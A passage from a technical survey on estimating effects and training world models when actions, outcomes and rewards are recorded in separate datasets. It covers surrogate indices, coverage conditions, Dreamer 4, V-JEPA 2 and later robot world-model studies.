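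Two groups with different policies can even rescue the case where both actions have the same effect. Yamane, Yger and colleagues (2018), in *Uplift Modeling from Separate Labels*, give the example of a company that knows who received an advertisement by email and who bought the product, but cannot link the two lists. If it has both lists for two groups that received the advertisement at different rates, then

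$$r(R) - r(L) = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{q_1 - q_2}$$

where $m_k$ is the average outcome in group $k$ and $q_k$ is the share of the group that received R, here the advertisement. Suppose two clinics give R to 20% and 70% of their patients and see average rewards of 0.2 and 0.7. The difference is then 1, with no need for a next state. Patients at the two clinics must respond to treatment in the same way, and the estimate becomes unreliable when the clinics' treatment rates are close.

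Economists often use the version in which the reward depends only on the states. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) estimates the long-term effect of a policy without waiting years for the outcome. It uses two samples. The first contains treatment assignments and short-term results from an experiment. The second contains short-term and long-term results, but not who received the treatment. The method uses the second sample to fit a model that predicts the long-term result from the short-term ones, then compares the model's average prediction between the treatment groups in the first sample. The short-term results act as the next state, and the long-term result acts as the reward.

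Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California that ran at four sites and had nine years of outcomes. They hid the long-term outcomes at one site and the treatment assignments at the other three. Their estimate from six quarters of employment, earnings and benefit records was close to the actual nine-year effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from measuring the effect directly. They could check the estimate only because they had the hidden data. The method assumes that the long-term outcome is independent of the treatment, given the short-term results and people's characteristics before treatment. They point out that this assumption cannot be tested with the two samples alone.

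*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that this assumption can fail even if the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term results. It fails if something unrecorded affects both short-term and long-term results, as the patients' robustness does in the earlier example. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to handle hidden influences. Analysts who would rather not make such assumptions can settle for bounds. D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel (2025) derive these for linear regressions in *Linear Regressions with Combined Data*.

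### Coverage for each missing field

Pooling the two sets can hide gaps in coverage. Suppose the agent in A always takes L and the agent in B always takes R, with 500 runs each. The pooled data have an action column and a reward column, and each action is taken in half of the runs. The concentrability coefficient for either action therefore appears to be 2, which suggests adequate coverage.

But L never appears with a reward, and R never appears with a recorded action. If every run in B pays 0.5, L could pay 0 or 1 without changing either dataset, so the data do not show which action pays more. The coefficient for "always L" is infinite in B, and the one for "always R" is infinite in A. Each set has to cover whatever the learner needs from it:

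| The reward depends on | A has to contain | B has to contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States only | Every action the target policy takes | Every transition those actions can cause |
| The action | Every action the target policy takes, and every action the agent in B took in the same states | Every action the target policy takes |

Unusually, the second row requires A to contain every action that the agent in B took. Otherwise, the mixture in step 2 includes an unknown distribution, which can spoil the estimates for the other actions as well.

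Source data can include values that never occur in the target population without doing harm. *Efficient Estimation Under Data Fusion* (2021) gives a general framework in which the analyst learns each conditional distribution from whichever sources match the target population for that distribution. The framework explicitly allows those sources to contain such extra values.

### Dreamer 4

Large video models are rarely trained on data split strictly into A and B, but many are trained on records that are missing different things. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of gameplay that OpenAI had paid players to record for Video PreTraining. Dreamer 4 first trains a world model, a network that predicts the next frames from earlier frames and actions. It then trains a policy on play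 simulated by this model, without acting in the real game.

Hafner and colleagues tested how many recorded actions the world model needs by training it on all the video but hiding most of the actions. Where an action was missing, the model received a learned placeholder and had to predict the range of outcomes that any likely action could cause. The table shows how closely 16 predicted frames matched the real ones on two measures of image similarity. The scores are scaled so that 0% is the result of training with no actions and 100% is the result of training with all of them.

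| Actions available in training | Pixel accuracy (PSNR) | Structural similarity (SSIM) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| Only in the Overworld, tested in the Nether and the End | 76% | 80% |

So about 4% of the actions gave most of the benefit. The last row concerns parts of the game, such as the Nether, that look very different from the Overworld, where play begins. The model was trained on videos of these parts, but without actions. The data therefore do not identify what each key does there. If the game had swapped some keys in the Nether and the players had known, the videos would have looked the same. The network carried over the keys' meanings from the Overworld, which happened to be right, much as HILP treated the unrecorded doorway as open floor. The videos still mattered, because a model trained without footage of the Nether predicted it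 poorly.

These scores measure only prediction. The Dreamer 4 agent that found diamonds trained with the actions for all 2,541 hours. Its rewards came from game events in the logs, which Hafner and colleagues converted to 0 or 1 for 20 tasks. Because the agent learned from complete records, its results do not show how well an agent would play with only 100 hours of actions. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%. OpenAI's offline agent, which imitated internet videos with inferred actions, mostly got no further than making sticks.

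Half of the training sequences showed the player completing a task. Hafner and colleagues did not train the world model's predictions on that half, because a model trained on sequences selected for success would predict success too often. In the two-action example, if we kept only the runs that reached $x$, both actions would seem certain to reach it.

*Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories* (Alles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did test policies trained with few recorded actions, though on much simpler simulated robots. All trajectories had rewards, but only 5% had actions. The world model uses one set of latent actions for all the data. It infers the latent action from the real action where there is one and from the next observation otherwise. Its average return across 12 datasets was 62.4. A similar method averaged 45.9 when trained only on the 5% with actions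 and 63.3 when trained with every action. The effect varied considerably between datasets, and on expert data for the cheetah, adding the action-free trajectories lowered the score from 69.1 to 52.4, although the second figure varied a lot between runs.

### V-JEPA 2 and later robot models

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used far less data with actions and no rewards. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict their encoded content. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict how an action will change the encoded scene, using less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm.

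The robot recordings include the position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand in every frame, and Assran and colleagues define an action as the change in these from one frame to the next. Actions can therefore be computed from any log that tracks the hand. Different actions also have different effects almost by definition, as step 2 of the derivation requires. The robot's low-level controller turns the desired change into motor commands.

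The user supplies the goal as an image, and the system plans towards it much as PLDM does, replanning after every action. Assran and colleagues tested this on arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. The system picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. Octo, a policy that clones recorded actions, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. When the task was just to grasp the box, the system succeeded in only 25% of trials and Octo in none.

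The pick-and-place tasks needed two intermediate images as well as the final one, so the user supplied part of the plan. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. The camera often does not show the robot's base, and the image alone then does not determine which direction a command refers to. The comparison with Octo does not isolate the value of the internet video, because the two systems also choose actions differently.

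Some later studies vary one kind of data at a time. *OpenNWM* (2026), a paper on a navigation model, kept the recorded actions fixed and increased the action-free video from 25% to 100% of the available pool, which reduced prediction error by 6%. *Olaf-World* (2026) instead varied the labelled data, from none to 50 videos (about two hours). As labels increased, the model's generated videos followed the commanded actions much more accurately, with the steepest gains from the first few videos, but image quality hardly changed. Extra video and extra actions thus seem to improve different things, as expected if they fill different gaps.

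*DreamDojo* (2026) reports that its robot model gained only marginally from first learning to predict human videos without action information. Adding latent actions to that stage brought its performance much closer to that of a model trained with the true hand movements. Dreamer 4 may have had an easier task, because its videos with and without actions show the same game with the same controls, whereas DreamDojo has to transfer what it learns from human hands to a robot.

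*RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the frozen encoder and goal images of V-JEPA 2 and scales up the network that predicts the effects of actions. More hours of robot data do not necessarily improve coverage if they all come from experts, who rarely make the bad moves that a planner has to compare with good ones. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) therefore supplements the expert recordings with small disturbances, the movements of trained policies and a broad range of other feasible actions. It also trains the model's internal features to predict how the robot's arms will move, because broader data alone did not guarantee that the features would represent the effects of actions.
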